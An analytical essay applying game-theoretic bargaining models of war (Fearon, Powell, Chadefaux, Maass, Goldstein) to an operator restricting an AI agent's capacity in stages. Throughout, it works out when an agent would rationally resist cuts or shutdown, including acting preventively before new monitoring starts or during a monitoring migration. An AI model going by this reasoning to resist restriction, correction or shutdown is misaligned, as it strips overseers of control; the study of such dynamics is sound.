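With c = 2 and δ = 0.9, each cut is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Suppose the operator has withdrawn half of the agent's capacity. Resisting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the agent. If it accepts a cut of 0.02, it gets 0.48 in this round and a position worth 0.48 × 10 − 2 = 2.8 in the next, which is worth 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52 now. The total is 0.48 + 2.52 = 3, so the agent does as well by accepting as by resisting. The same calculation applies in the next round, when 0.52 of its capacity has been withdrawn.

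A more patient agent tolerates only much smaller cuts. With δ = 0.99, the tolerated cut shrinks to 0.0002, because the agent gives more weight to later rounds, when its odds will be worse. Doubling c, the cost of resisting, doubles the size of each cut.

In Fearon's model, the equal cuts continue until the agent has nothing left. They can end sooner if the agent is free to give up its remaining capacity without penalty. In the example with δ = 0.9, once the agent holds 0.2, resisting is worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0, the same as giving up everything. The operator therefore makes 15 small cuts, which reduce the agent's capacity from 0.5 to 0.2, and then takes the rest at once. With δ = 0.99, it needs 2,400 small cuts before the agent will surrender the last 2 per cent.

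When δ = 0.9, keeping half of its capacity forever would be worth 5 to the agent, while its position under the series of cuts is worth 3. The difference of 2 is exactly what the agent would lose by fighting. The agent eventually loses everything, but most of that loss comes late enough that giving up 2 now to contest it brings no gain.

### When the operator stops without a promise

In the equal-slices case the operator never has a reason to stop. Whether it stops depends on how strongly the odds respond to capacity. Fearon describes this with a straight line,

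p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx,

bounded by 0 and 1. The two sides have even odds when each controls half, and the slope b measures how much the operator's chance of winning improves as it withdraws more.

When b is below 1, the odds move less than the capacity does. The cuts then converge to

x* = ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b).

For c = 1, δ = 0.9 and b = 0.5, this gives 0.5 + 0.1/0.5 = 0.7. An operator that starts at 0.5 first withdraws about 0.018, and each later cut covers one eleventh of the remaining distance to 0.7. The operator reaches 0.62 after ten rounds and 0.67 after twenty.

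At a restriction of 0.7, the agent holds 0.3 of its capacity but would win a fight with probability 0.4. Resisting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, and keeping 0.3 for ever is also worth 3. If the operator tightened the restriction to 0.72, accepting would be worth 0.28 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.89, so the agent would resist. The operator would then expect 6 minus its own cost of fighting, compared with 7 from holding at 0.7. Stopping at 0.7 is therefore in the operator's interest, and the agent does not have to trust an announcement that it will stop. Each earlier cut reduced what the agent had to lose by more than it reduced its chance of winning, so the agent became more willing to fight as it lost capacity.

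The same force leads an operator that has withdrawn too much capacity to return some of it. With 0.9 withdrawn, the agent has a tenth of its capacity and a 0.3 chance of winning a fight, so fighting is worth 2 to it and its present position is worth only 1. The operator's best move is to reduce the share withdrawn, first to 0.88 and eventually to 0.7.

The stopping point exists only if b is below 1 − 2c(1 − δ), which is 0.8 here. Otherwise, the formula gives an x* of 1 or more, and the operator can remove everything. When b exceeds 1, the odds change by more than the capacity does, and each cut makes the next one easier. The following table compares three slopes, all with c = 1, δ = 0.9 and half of the capacity withdrawn at the start.

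| Slope b | First cut | Later cuts | How the series ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | shrink | the agent keeps 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.010 | stay equal | the agent loses everything, the last 0.1 in a single cut |
| 1.5 | 0.007 | grow | the agent loses everything, the last 0.23 in a single cut after about 25 smaller ones |

The agent whose odds fall fastest as it loses capacity insists on the smallest first cut, but it still loses everything. With b = 1.5, the starting point also matters. If the operator had withdrawn less than 0.3 at the start, the agent would be strong enough to make the operator give capacity back round after round, until the operator controlled almost nothing. Fearon calls this case offence-dominant and the case with b below 1 defence-dominant.

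An AI agent might be near the defence-dominant case if its odds depended mainly on abilities it acquired in training, which it would keep if it lost a tool. It would be nearer the other case if its permissions reinforced one another, so that computing time were little use without storage and storage little use without access.

These results do not depend much on the operator's right to dictate terms. Fearon also considers other ways of bargaining in which either side can fight instead of agreeing, focusing on peaceful paths along which x moves in only one direction. If each side would fight over at least some divisions, flat odds lead to a division near the middle unless the starting point is extreme. Steep odds lead to the elimination or near-elimination of the weaker side unless the two start out roughly equal. The exception is the equal-slices case, p(x) = x, in which neither side would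 ever fight over a division it expected to last. The outcome then depends on who makes the proposals, and the agent loses everything only because the operator sets the terms.

### Cuts that cannot be small

A tool such as a network connection is usually either available or not, so an operator cannot withdraw it in very small steps. Fearon shows that a minimum cut size can end gradual restriction altogether if both sides are patient enough.

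Suppose an agent started with twenty equally valuable tools and the operator has withdrawn ten. Let p(x) = x, with c = 2 and δ = 0.99. The smallest possible cut is now 0.05, while the largest that the agent would accept in the continuous game is 0.0002. If the operator tried to take an eleventh tool, resisting would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 2 = 48 to the agent. Accepting would be worth only 0.45 × 100 = 45, even if the agent were certain that the operator would take no more tools after that, so the agent would resist. The operator would get 50 minus its costs from the fight and 50 from making no further cuts, so it stops and the agent keeps its ten remaining tools permanently.

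The operator does not always prefer to wait. Take the flatter odds with b = 0.5, the same patience, and a fight that reduces each side's payoff by 2, and suppose the operator has withdrawn four of the twenty tools. It wins a fight with probability 0.35, so fighting is worth 35 − 2 = 33. Holding is worth only 20, so it will not hold. The agent expects 65 − 2 = 63 from resisting. If it gives up a fifth tool instead, it gets 0.75 in this round and then faces an operator that is still dissatisfied, for a total of about 60.6, so it resists at once. A permanent division with seven tools withdrawn would be better for both, at 35 for the operator and 65 for the agent. But once the operator had withdrawn seven tools, it could expect 40.5 from a fight, so it would not keep to that division.

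Dividing capacity more finely helps only up to a point. Fearon finds that, for any fixed minimum piece size, sufficiently patient players end up with either a frozen division or a fight. The size of the pieces matters less when players are less patient. At δ = 0.9, a tool worth 0.05 per round is worth 0.5 in total, so an agent in the first example that expected no further cut would give it up to avoid a fight costing 2.

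An operator that wants to reduce an agent's capacity without a contest therefore has a reason to prefer restrictions it can tighten in small steps. It can lower a compute budget by 1 per cent or shorten a run by a minute, whereas revoking a credential removes everything the credential allowed.

### One cut that changes the odds

Gradual restriction can also fail when cuts of any size are possible but one particular cut sharply changes each side's odds of winning a conflict. Fearon's examples are rivers, mountain passes, fortified borders, and land that gives its holder a military advantage, such as the Golan Heights. Losing two kilometres of plain may have little effect on the outcome of a war, but losing the next two may have a large effect if they contain the only bridge.

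Suppose the operator has withdrawn 0.4 of the agent's capacity and has an even chance of winning a fight. Any further cut would remove a permission on which most of the others depend, raising the operator's chance to 0.7. Let the discount factor δ be 0.99, and let a fight reduce each side's payoff by 2. The agent gets 48 by resisting now. If it accepts a cut of only 0.01, it gets 0.59 in this round and then a position worth 0.3 × 100 − 2 = 28, for a discounted total of 28.3. The agent therefore fights over a hundredth of its capacity. The operator has no reason to call off the cut, because fighting is also worth 48 to it and leaving 0.4 withdrawn is worth only 40. Both sides would do better with a permanent equal division, which would give each 50, but the operator cannot credibly promise to stop there because the further cut would leave it able to take more. This is the commitment problem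 Fearon described in 1995, confined here to a single step.

The corresponding permission for an AI agent would generally be one that gives it any influence outside its own session. Reducing the agent's compute budget might barely change its odds, while removing its only outside connection might reduce them to nearly zero. An operator can look for such permissions in advance by comparing how much each restriction would change the agent's position with how much useful capacity it would take away.

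The agent's estimate of its odds might jump even if the actual odds do not. Fearon credits the political scientist Harrison Wagner with suggesting that people may not think in smooth probabilities. A government may believe that it has a chance with its present territory but would surely lose with any less. An agent that reasoned this way would respond to a small cut as if it were decisive.

Powell questions how easily a jump leads to war. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size is enough if the side making demands is dissatisfied and both sides are sufficiently patient. Powell traces this to Fearon's assumption that fighting causes a one-time loss, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits when players are very patient. If a fight instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure a fight. For d = 0.2, the operator's chance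 of winning would have to rise by at least 25 percentage points in one step. For an AI system, a contested shutdown that loses a few days of work is closer to Fearon's version, while one that does lasting damage to the system or to what it runs on is closer to Powell's.

### Unequal patience and unclear cuts

Fearon gives both players the same discount factor. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that the peaceful result can fail if one side values the future more than the other, or if there are more than two players. An operator under a deadline and an agent built for long projects could easily differ in patience.

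In an example with b = 0.5 and a fighting cost of 1 for each side, the operator has withdrawn 0.2 of the capacity and wins a fight with probability 0.35. If both have δ = 0.9, the peaceful series is worth 4.5 to the operator and a fight is worth 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so it cuts gradually. If the agent's discount factor is instead 0.999, the agent will accept a first cut of no more than about 0.0003. At that pace, an operator with δ = 0.9 gets only about 2.03 from the series, so it prefers to force the fight. The agent's reluctance to give up even tiny amounts therefore protects it only if the operator is patient enough not to fight.

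The agent must also be able to see how large each cut is. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, analyses a game in which one player claims resources and the other sees only a noisy signal of the claim before accepting or rejecting it. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than the responder would knowingly allow. The responder must therefore sometimes reject the claim, even though both players know each other's preferences. In the most efficient equilibrium, the risk of conflict falls as the signal becomes more precise and disappears when it is perfect. Assurances alone do not reduce the risk, because a claimant taking too much would give the same ones.

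Wolitzky also studies a repeated version, meant to capture slice-by-slice demands, in which a single rejection leads to permanent conflict. The probability that conflict has begun approaches 1 as the rounds continue. An agent might be in the responder's position if its tasks slowed down and it could not tell whether the operator had reduced its computing budget or the servers were busy. In Fearon's model, the operator can keep making cuts forever without a fight partly because the agent measures each one exactly. Hiding the size of a cut therefore makes resistance more likely, and a record that the agent can check would help an operator avoid it.

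### Salami tactics

The strategy was familiar long before Fearon modelled it. Mátyás Rákosi, who led the Hungarian Communists, claimed in the late 1940s to have sliced off his opponents like salami. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling traces the method to children. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon its parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight.

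Schelling explains the child's success differently from Fearon. The parents have a rule but haven't decided exactly what breaks it, and no single step seems different enough from the last to justify making a scene. An intruder can start with a step too small to provoke a reaction and gradually go further. In Fearon's game, the agent sees every cut and knows where the series leads, but accepts each one because it would lose at least as much by fighting as it could save. Better foresight would therefore protect an AI agent against the kind of erosion Schelling describes, but would not help it in Fearon's game.

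Another of Schelling's examples is closer to an operator's position. He observes that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force. Turning off the water and electricity and letting the discomfort accumulate works as well, since the tenant then has no single violent act to respond to. Schelling adds that "Salami tactics do not always work". He suggests that the Korean War may have begun as a probe that its planners expected to be too small to provoke an American response. A defender can make such probes less attractive by sometimes reacting unpredictably to minor intrusions.

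In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) models the choice as a single move that others may follow. A state seizes something of limited value, and its rival decides whether to retaliate. Maass derives five conditions that make the tactic attractive, most of which have a close counterpart in Fearon's model.

| Maass's condition | Counterpart in Fearon's model |
|---|---|
| Retaliation is costly for the rival | A higher c allows larger cuts |
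| The rival is unlikely to reverse the move | A higher p(x) moves the stopping point further out |
| The move costs little | Cuts are free for the operator |
| The rival has little fear of further moves | None, because the agent foresees every later cut |
| The first move opens the way to more | The stopping point has not yet been reached |

The main difference is in the fourth condition. In Maass's model, the rival accepts a loss when the cost of retaliating exceeds v × (i + f), where v is the chance of reversing the move, i is the loss from the move and f is the further loss the rival expects. In the earlier example with a dial, the agent had a 0.2 chance of resisting successfully and a cost of 1. By Maass's formula, it accepts a cut of 3 as long as it expects to lose less than 2 afterwards. Its choice then depends on what it believes about the operator's intentions, so the operator has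 an incentive to present its aims as limited. Maass describes how the United States did this while taking Florida from Spain. It renounced any claim to Texas in 1819, and six years later John Quincy Adams told his envoy to raise the question of moving the border.

The size of the cut is fixed in Maass's model, whereas Fearon's operator can reduce it until even an agent that expects to lose everything will accept it. Fearon's operator therefore does not need to reassure the agent. An operator that restricts the agent in large steps is closer to Maass's case and depends more on what the agent believes.

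### Whether capacity behaves like territory

In Fearon's model, territory is both what the states want and the source of their strength. An agent's capacity may not play both roles, because its chance of resisting might depend mostly on how capable the underlying model is and little on its current permissions. Fearon works out the case in which the odds do not depend on x. The operator then makes a single cut, to p + c(1 − δ). With even odds, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, it moves from 0.5 to 0.6 in one round, whereas under p(x) = x it would take ten rounds to get there and would then keep cutting. An agent whose strength comes from its abilities has less reason to resist a moderate cut, because accepting it does not make later resistance harder.

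A cut can still affect later rounds if they start from it. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies players who start each negotiation from their latest division. They may refuse a concession because it would carry over to the next negotiation, even at the risk of a breakdown. But Pei finds equilibria with almost no waste when the players are patient and taking a firm position costs very little.

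Some permissions, though, may affect the odds of winning a conflict without helping with the agent's task. Chadefaux models this by separating the benefits that players want from the capabilities that decide who would win a fight, and letting them bargain over both. With two players and two rounds, they never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. An operator that could separate an agent's permissions in this way would have more options than one that could only increase or reduce the agent's capacity.

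The assumption of even odds at one half also comes from conflicts between similar states. With b = 0.5, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, raising the operator's chance of winning by 0.1 at every level moves the stopping point from 0.7 to 0.9, and raising it by 0.15 removes the stopping point. Gradual cuts are useful only against an agent that has a real chance of winning. If the operator won 95 per cent of fights whatever the agent held, resisting would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, and the agent would accept a shutdown in the first round.

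The operator in Fearon's model also always wants more. A state gains from any land it takes, but an operator loses useful work when it restricts an agent, and may have no use for the capacity it withdraws. Suppose the operator's best choice is to leave the agent 4/9 of its capacity, as in the earlier example with diminishing benefits, and the agent knows this. With b = 0.5, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and half of the capacity already withdrawn, the agent can expect 4.44 if it accepts the whole cut at once and 4 if it resists. It accepts a cut about three times as large as the first slice in Fearon's equilibrium, because no further cuts will follow. An operator that restricts an agent to learn about it might even restore capacity later. In both cases gradual cuts could be a mistake, because to the agent they look like those of an operator with no limit in mind.

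The operator must also know c and p well, since Fearon's equilibrium leaves the agent exactly indifferent between accepting and resisting in every round. Suppose p(x) = x and δ = 0.9, and the operator believes that c, the agent's cost of resisting, is 2 when it is only 1. The operator makes a first cut of 0.02, but the agent would accept at most 0.01, so it resists. An unsure operator can make smaller cuts to be safe, but it may then restrict the agent more slowly than necessary.

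The assumption about timing may be the least suited to software. A state that loses a province can fight back with the army it had the day before, but an operator may be able to revoke a permission so quickly that the agent has to resist with whatever capacity is left. The relevant odds are then p(x′), not p(x). If the operator removes everything in one cut, p(1) = 1, so the agent gets −c from resisting and 0 from accepting. It therefore accepts, and the operator has no need to make a series of small cuts. Fearon's basic rules let the agent fight only after a cut. If it could also act earlier, it would have to do so while it still had the capacity that the cut would remove.

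## When expected cuts make early resistance pay

An agent that resists before a cut may have to act in a round when the operator has taken nothing. Whether this benefits the agent depends on how much worse its position is about to become and how much the operator can offer it in the meantime.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), worked out the same problem for states. When two states know that one of them will soon grow stronger, and neither can bind itself to future terms, the declining state may start a war that both would have liked to avoid. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

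An agent in this position would be resisting the terms on which it keeps running, even if the operator never meant to shut it down. In the series of small slices, the operator controlled the pace and could keep each cut tolerable. Here the agent's odds are about to drop by a fixed amount, for instance because a new monitoring system starts next week, and neither side can change the date.

### The inequality in a two-round game

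Let the agent's whole capacity be worth 1 per round. In each round the operator decides how much capacity to leave the agent, which then accepts or resists. If the agent resists, its chance of winning is r₁ in round 1 and a lower r₂ in round 2, and the winner holds the whole capacity for the rest of the game. Resisting reduces the agent's payoff by c, and δ is the discount factor. Chadefaux solves this game for two states, and the inequality below is his with the symbols changed.

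In round 2, fighting is worth r₂ − c to the agent. The operator leaves it exactly that much and takes the rest. (If r₂ is below c, the operator takes everything.) In round 1, resisting is worth r₁(1 + δ) − c, because success secures both rounds. An agent that accepts can get at most its whole capacity now, which is worth 1, and then r₂ − c a round later. It therefore resists, however generous the operator is in round 1, when

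r₁(1 + δ) − c > 1 + δ(r₂ − c),

which rearranges to

δ(r₁ − r₂) > (1 − r₁) + (1 − δ)c.

The left-hand side is the coming fall in the agent's odds, discounted by one round. On the right, 1 − r₁ is the whole capacity minus what the agent's present odds are worth in a single round, which is how much more the operator can offer the agent in round 1. The last term is what the agent gains by delaying the cost of a fight.

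With r₁ = 0.8, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.22. The table gives one case above this value and one below it.

| Odds in round 2 | Discounted fall in odds | Resist in round 1 | Most the agent can get by accepting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.32 | 1.36 | accepts |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.32 | 1.18 | resists |

In the upper row the operator can take 0.04 in round 1 without a fight, while in the lower row it meets resistance even if it leaves the agent's capacity untouched. Both sides would do better if the agent kept 0.75 in each round. That would give the agent 1.425 instead of 1.32, and the operator 0.475 instead of 0.38 minus its own cost of fighting. But once round 2 arrives, the operator can and will take all but 0.2.

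Fearon points out that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If the agent could commit in round 1 to fighting in round 2 rather than accepting 0.2, its bargaining position would not collapse, and it would have no reason to fight early. Reassurance about the operator's motives would not help, because the model already assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants.

With only two rounds, the inequality never holds for an agent whose odds are below one half, because one round without cuts makes up for too much of what the agent stands to lose. Fearon's own game has no last round, and much weaker agents resist in it. Take c = 1, δ = 0.9 and current odds of 0.3, so that resisting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. If the odds are about to fall to 0.25, the agent can get up to 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 by accepting, so it accepts. If they are about to fall to 0.2, it can get no more than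 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 by accepting, so it resists. In Fearon's notation, where p₁ and p₂ are the stronger side's chances of winning before and after the shift, the condition for resisting is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The problem is worse when the agent is more patient. With δ = 0.99, an expected fall from 0.3 to 0.29 is enough to make fighting now the better choice, since it is worth 29 and the best alternative is worth 1 + 0.99 × 28 = 28.72. An agent that expects to run for a long time and cares about all of that time would react to a change that a short-lived agent would ignore.

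Fearon is cautious about how often this reasoning alone starts wars. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not have made an enforceable promise of restraint in the Balkans. Yet the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made them more willing to take a risk. His other example is closer to a restriction schedule. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. The war that followed may have grown out of this dispute over a minor concession.

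### Powell's condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same structure outside international relations, in published models of coups, civil wars and legislation. Rebels fight while the government is weak because the weakness will probably be brief. A party that rarely wins office uses its turn to surround its policy with procedures that are hard to undo. The rigidity has drawbacks for the party, but its opponents would repeal anything less rigid. An agent might have a similar window while an operator moved its monitoring from one system to another. The agent's odds of resisting successfully would be better during the move than after it, even though its usual odds would not be falling over time.

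Powell's general condition rests on what each side can secure by force. Let M₂(t) be the value the agent can secure by fighting in round t, and M₁(t + 1) the value the operator can secure by fighting in the next round. Let B be the present value of all the capacity from round t onwards. A fight is unavoidable when

M₂(t) + δM₁(t + 1) > B.

The agent's claim today and the operator's claim tomorrow then add up to more than there is to divide, and no believable offer can satisfy both. Powell subtracts the operator's present claim from each side and arrives at an equivalent form,

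δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left-hand side measures how fast power shifts towards the operator. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the operator and the agent together save by not fighting.

Suppose δ = 0.9, so that B = 10, and a fight destroys a tenth of everything. A sure winner would then get 9, and an agent with odds of 0.4 can secure 3.6. If its odds are about to fall to 0.3, the operator can secure 6.3 next round, which is worth 5.67 now. The two claims total 9.27, which is less than the 10 available. If the agent's odds are about to fall to 0.15 instead, the operator's claim is worth 6.89 now. The total is then 10.49, which exceeds 10, so the agent fights.

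For very patient players, the condition reduces to the threshold already given for a sudden jump in the odds: Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the drop in one round and d is the fraction of benefits that a fight destroys. If d = 0.1, the drop has to exceed about 11 percentage points.

Powell also shows that the condition can never hold in a game that stays the same from round to round. An operator that restricts an agent once and then makes no further changes does not give it this reason to act early, although a constant risk of shutdown can give it a different one.

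It is less certain that actual shifts are ever large enough. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may look implausible, partly because states can respond to a setback by arming. Economic growth in particular seems too slow to produce one. This doubt is weaker for software, because one change of permissions could reduce an agent's chance of resisting successfully from appreciable to negligible within seconds. But an operator, unlike a state facing a rival's economic growth, can choose to make the change smaller.

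### Acting early and acting first

The word "preempt", used broadly to mean resisting before an expected cut, covers two motives that writers on war distinguish. A side starts a *preventive* war because it expects to be weaker later, and a *preemptive* war because moving first gives it an advantage. A preemptive war can happen even when neither side's strength is changing.

Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Both would gain from agreeing to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the betrayal.

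Suppose an agent has a 0.35 probability of resisting successfully if it moves before the operator, and 0.20 if the operator first tries to take everything. Suppose also that both players are very patient and a fight destroys a tenth of all benefits. The agent stays quiet only if it keeps at least 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 of its capacity. The operator wins with probability 0.8 if it moves first, so it holds back only if it gets at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. These shares add up to 1.035, so no division satisfies both. If the agent's probabilities were instead 0.30 when moving first and 0.25 when moving second, any share for the agent between 0.27 and 0.325 would keep both sides from acting.

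Powell covers both motives with one condition. A side that bargains this round instead of attacking hands the advantage of going first to the other side, so waiting itself shifts power. If a side wins with probability p + f when it attacks and p − f when the other attacks, waiting lowers that probability by 2f, and for patient players war follows when 2f(1 − d) > d. This is the preventive rule with 2f in place of Δ. In the first example 2f is 0.15, above the threshold of 0.11, and in the second it is 0.05, below it.

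The two motives still call for different precautions. An operator can address the preventive motive by making the agent's odds fall more slowly. Slower cuts do not reduce the preemptive motive, which depends on how much either side gains by surprise. An operator that can revoke everything at once gains a lot by moving first, and an agent that knows this has more reason to act before it sees any sign of a cut, provided that acting could achieve something.

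Fearon doubts that first-move advantages often rule out peace altogether. European leaders in 1914 thought the advantage of striking first was very large, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of stable settlements and so make other problems worse. The second example fits this view. Without any advantage in moving first, the operator and an agent with odds of 0.275 would both accept any share for the agent from about 0.25 to 0.35. The small advantage nearly halves that range, so an operator that slightly misjudges the agent's odds is more likely to land outside it. Fearon also notes that moving first can create a commitment problem only if it improves the odds. If it merely reduces the losses from a fight, the range shrinks but no commitment problem appears.

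The operator may have its own reason to shut the agent down early. Powell describes a state that could deter its rival forever, but only by paying for deterrence in every round. If that costs more in the long run than a war, the state may prefer war. Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Partial restriction also has a running cost, because someone has to monitor what the agent does with the capacity it keeps. If the agent's remaining work will bring the operator 4 in total and monitoring will cost 5, the operator does better to shut the agent down at once, even if monitoring would work perfectly. An agent that knows both figures should expect the schedule to end in a shutdown.

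### Slow schedules

The conditions so far concern a drop in a single round. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, extends the analysis to shifts over any number of periods. He finds that a slow but persistent decline can also cause war, possibly only after a delay.

A made-up example shows why. Let δ = 0.99, so that all the capacity is worth 100, and suppose a fight destroys a tenth of it. The agent's chance of winning a fight is 0.5 and will fall by 2 percentage points a round for ten rounds, to 0.3. Fighting now secures 45 for the agent. The operator could secure 46.8 in the next round, worth 46.3 now, and the two claims total 91.3, well within 100. But if the operator waits ten rounds, it can secure 63, worth 57 now. An agent that never fights can therefore get at most 43, so it does better to fight at once. The total decline of 20 points is well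 above the threshold of 11, even though each step is far below it.

If the odds held steady for five rounds before falling, both sides would gain a little by waiting, and the fight would come just before the odds began to fall. The operator could not infer anything about the sixth round from five rounds without a fight.

A long timetable of mild cuts may therefore provoke a contest that no single cut would. In Fearon's later model of territory, small slices avoid a fight because the operator fits each one to what the agent will accept. In the example, the decline continues at 2 points a round regardless of what the agent would tolerate, so the example is a loose fit for an operator that can pause or slow down. It fits better when a law or contract fixes the dates, or when staff carry out a timetable that nobody has authority to change.

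### Bargaining over the odds themselves

In the models of decline, the two sides can bargain over everything except power. In Chadefaux's two-round game, they don't fight if they can also divide the sources of power, because the rising side can then give up some of its future strength in advance.

In the two-round case from the table, the agent resisted because its odds were going to fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Suppose the operator agrees in round 1 to cut less of what those odds depend on, so that they fall only to 0.6. Accepting is then worth up to 1.36, compared with 1.32 for resisting. The agent does not have to believe any promise about round 2, because its odds in that round will protect it.

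States have made such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States limited a fleet that was on course to overtake Britain's, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux argues that such bargains are more common than the visible cases suggest, since a state that expects its growth to alarm others may never build the ships. He also notes that these bargains have limits, because nobody can hand over skill, morale or experience, and some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided into small parts.

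This is hard to carry over to an AI agent because the operator's purpose is usually different. Britain and the United States wanted security and could get it with fewer ships on both sides. An operator that restricts an agent for safety usually wants the agent's odds to fall, so leaving it the means to resist would defeat the purpose. The idea suits an operator that needs the capacity for something else, such as computing time for another project. That operator can take the computing time and leave in place any permission that matters more to the agent's position than to its work.

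### Plans that the agent can see

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that goes further. In their view, shifts of power fast enough to threaten war almost always come from a decision to arm. Because a weapons programme takes years to complete, a stronger rival that can see it can strike before the weapons are ready, and a state that foresees the strike does not start the programme. If build-ups were fully visible, the commitment problem would never cause a war, because deterrence would prevent the shift. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether a build-up is under way. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which aimed to stop a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist.

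An operator whose plans are fully visible will not begin a series of restrictions that the agent would resist. This is why the operator in the three-round game waited.

The argument applies poorly to AI agents in two ways. It depends on the years between starting a weapons programme and having the weapons, while a revoked permission takes effect immediately. The agent has time to respond only if the operator announces the cut or the agent can predict it. Deterrence also works only if the operator would lose more from the fight than it hopes to gain. In the eight-round version of the earlier game, where both sides had full information, the operator cut in the first round and accepted the fight.

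The argument about uncertainty is stronger. An agent may mistake routine maintenance for the first of many cuts and resist it, even though the operator never planned a series of cuts.

### Applications to AI

Goldstein applies this theory to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human abilities. He assumes that their goals conflict with ours and asks when the conflict would turn violent, given that fighting wastes resources that the two sides could have shared.

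One reason an operator and an agent might fight rather than settle is that they disagree about who would win. Benchmark scores do not translate into a probability of victory, there is no record of earlier conflicts to consult, and humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a fight over a restriction schedule would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, and the agent puts its chance of winning at 0.4 while the operator puts it at 0.1. The agent then expects 0.32 from a fight and the operator expects 0.72, and neither will settle for less. These demands add up to 1.04, more than the total value of 1, so the two sides fight although each believes it is acting sensibly. If both put the agent's chance at 0.25, the demands would add up to 0.8 and leave ample room for a settlement.

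Goldstein's second cause is a power shift in which humans are the declining side. He expects AI capabilities to grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and possibly faster still if AI systems improve their successors. Humanity could then not rely on any bargain it struck today. Under a restriction schedule, the agent is the declining side instead, but Goldstein's remarks on off-switches apply directly. An agreement that lets humans switch an AI system off itself transfers power, so the bargain changes the strength of the parties meant to keep it. Any cut that lowers the agent's odds does this to some degree.

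Goldstein also considers how far a conflict spreads. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fight and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the fight, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore each side's best choice only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint. People settle such problems with *focal points*, conspicuous stopping places that each expects the other to notice, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that humans and AI systems will share too few of them, since an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory. Permissions have some conspicuous boundaries, such as the one between reading files and changing them. An operator and an agent might both expect a dispute to stop at such a boundary, though nobody has shown that an agent would recognise it.

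Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reduce the conflict to one choice by each side. Under present law, they argue, a company has every incentive to switch off or retrain a system whose goals overlap 40 per cent with its own if a replacement's would overlap 80 per cent. The system has an incentive to resist, since either measure would stop it from achieving its goals. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which "attack" means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side. The matrix ranks each side's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the human side's rank first, and this ranking defines a prisoner's dilemma.

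| | AI acts peacefully | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans act peacefully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Humans do better by attacking whether the AI stays peaceful (4 rather than 3) or attacks (2 rather than 1), and the AI faces the same payoffs. So both attack, although both would have preferred peace. Threatening to punish the AI changes little, because it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein do not think a legal right against shutdown would solve the problem either, since humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI systems improved. They propose contract and property rights instead.

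This game involves no decline, so it is the same kind of case as the gunslingers. The earlier example of an advantage in moving first produces the same matrix if the agent holds 0.3 of the capacity and its odds are 0.275 when both sides attack together. The agent then gets 0.315 by attacking a peaceful operator, 0.30 from mutual peace, about 0.25 if both attack, and 0.18 if only the operator does. The operator gets 0.72 by attacking a peaceful agent, 0.70 from mutual peace, 0.65 if both attack, and 0.585 if only the agent does. If moving first improved the agent's odds by only 5 points, peace at the same division would be stable, so the dilemma depends on the size of that advantage.

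### Objections

The matrix gives each side two moves, but an operator who can restrict an agent by degrees has many. The matrix counts both a small cut and a shutdown as "attack", so it leaves out the cuts that an agent would accept. Partial cuts can therefore get the two sides out of the dilemma, but only as long as the agent judges each cut on its own. Once it expects more cuts, whether it should resist early depends on whether its odds of resisting successfully will fall by enough to satisfy Powell's condition.

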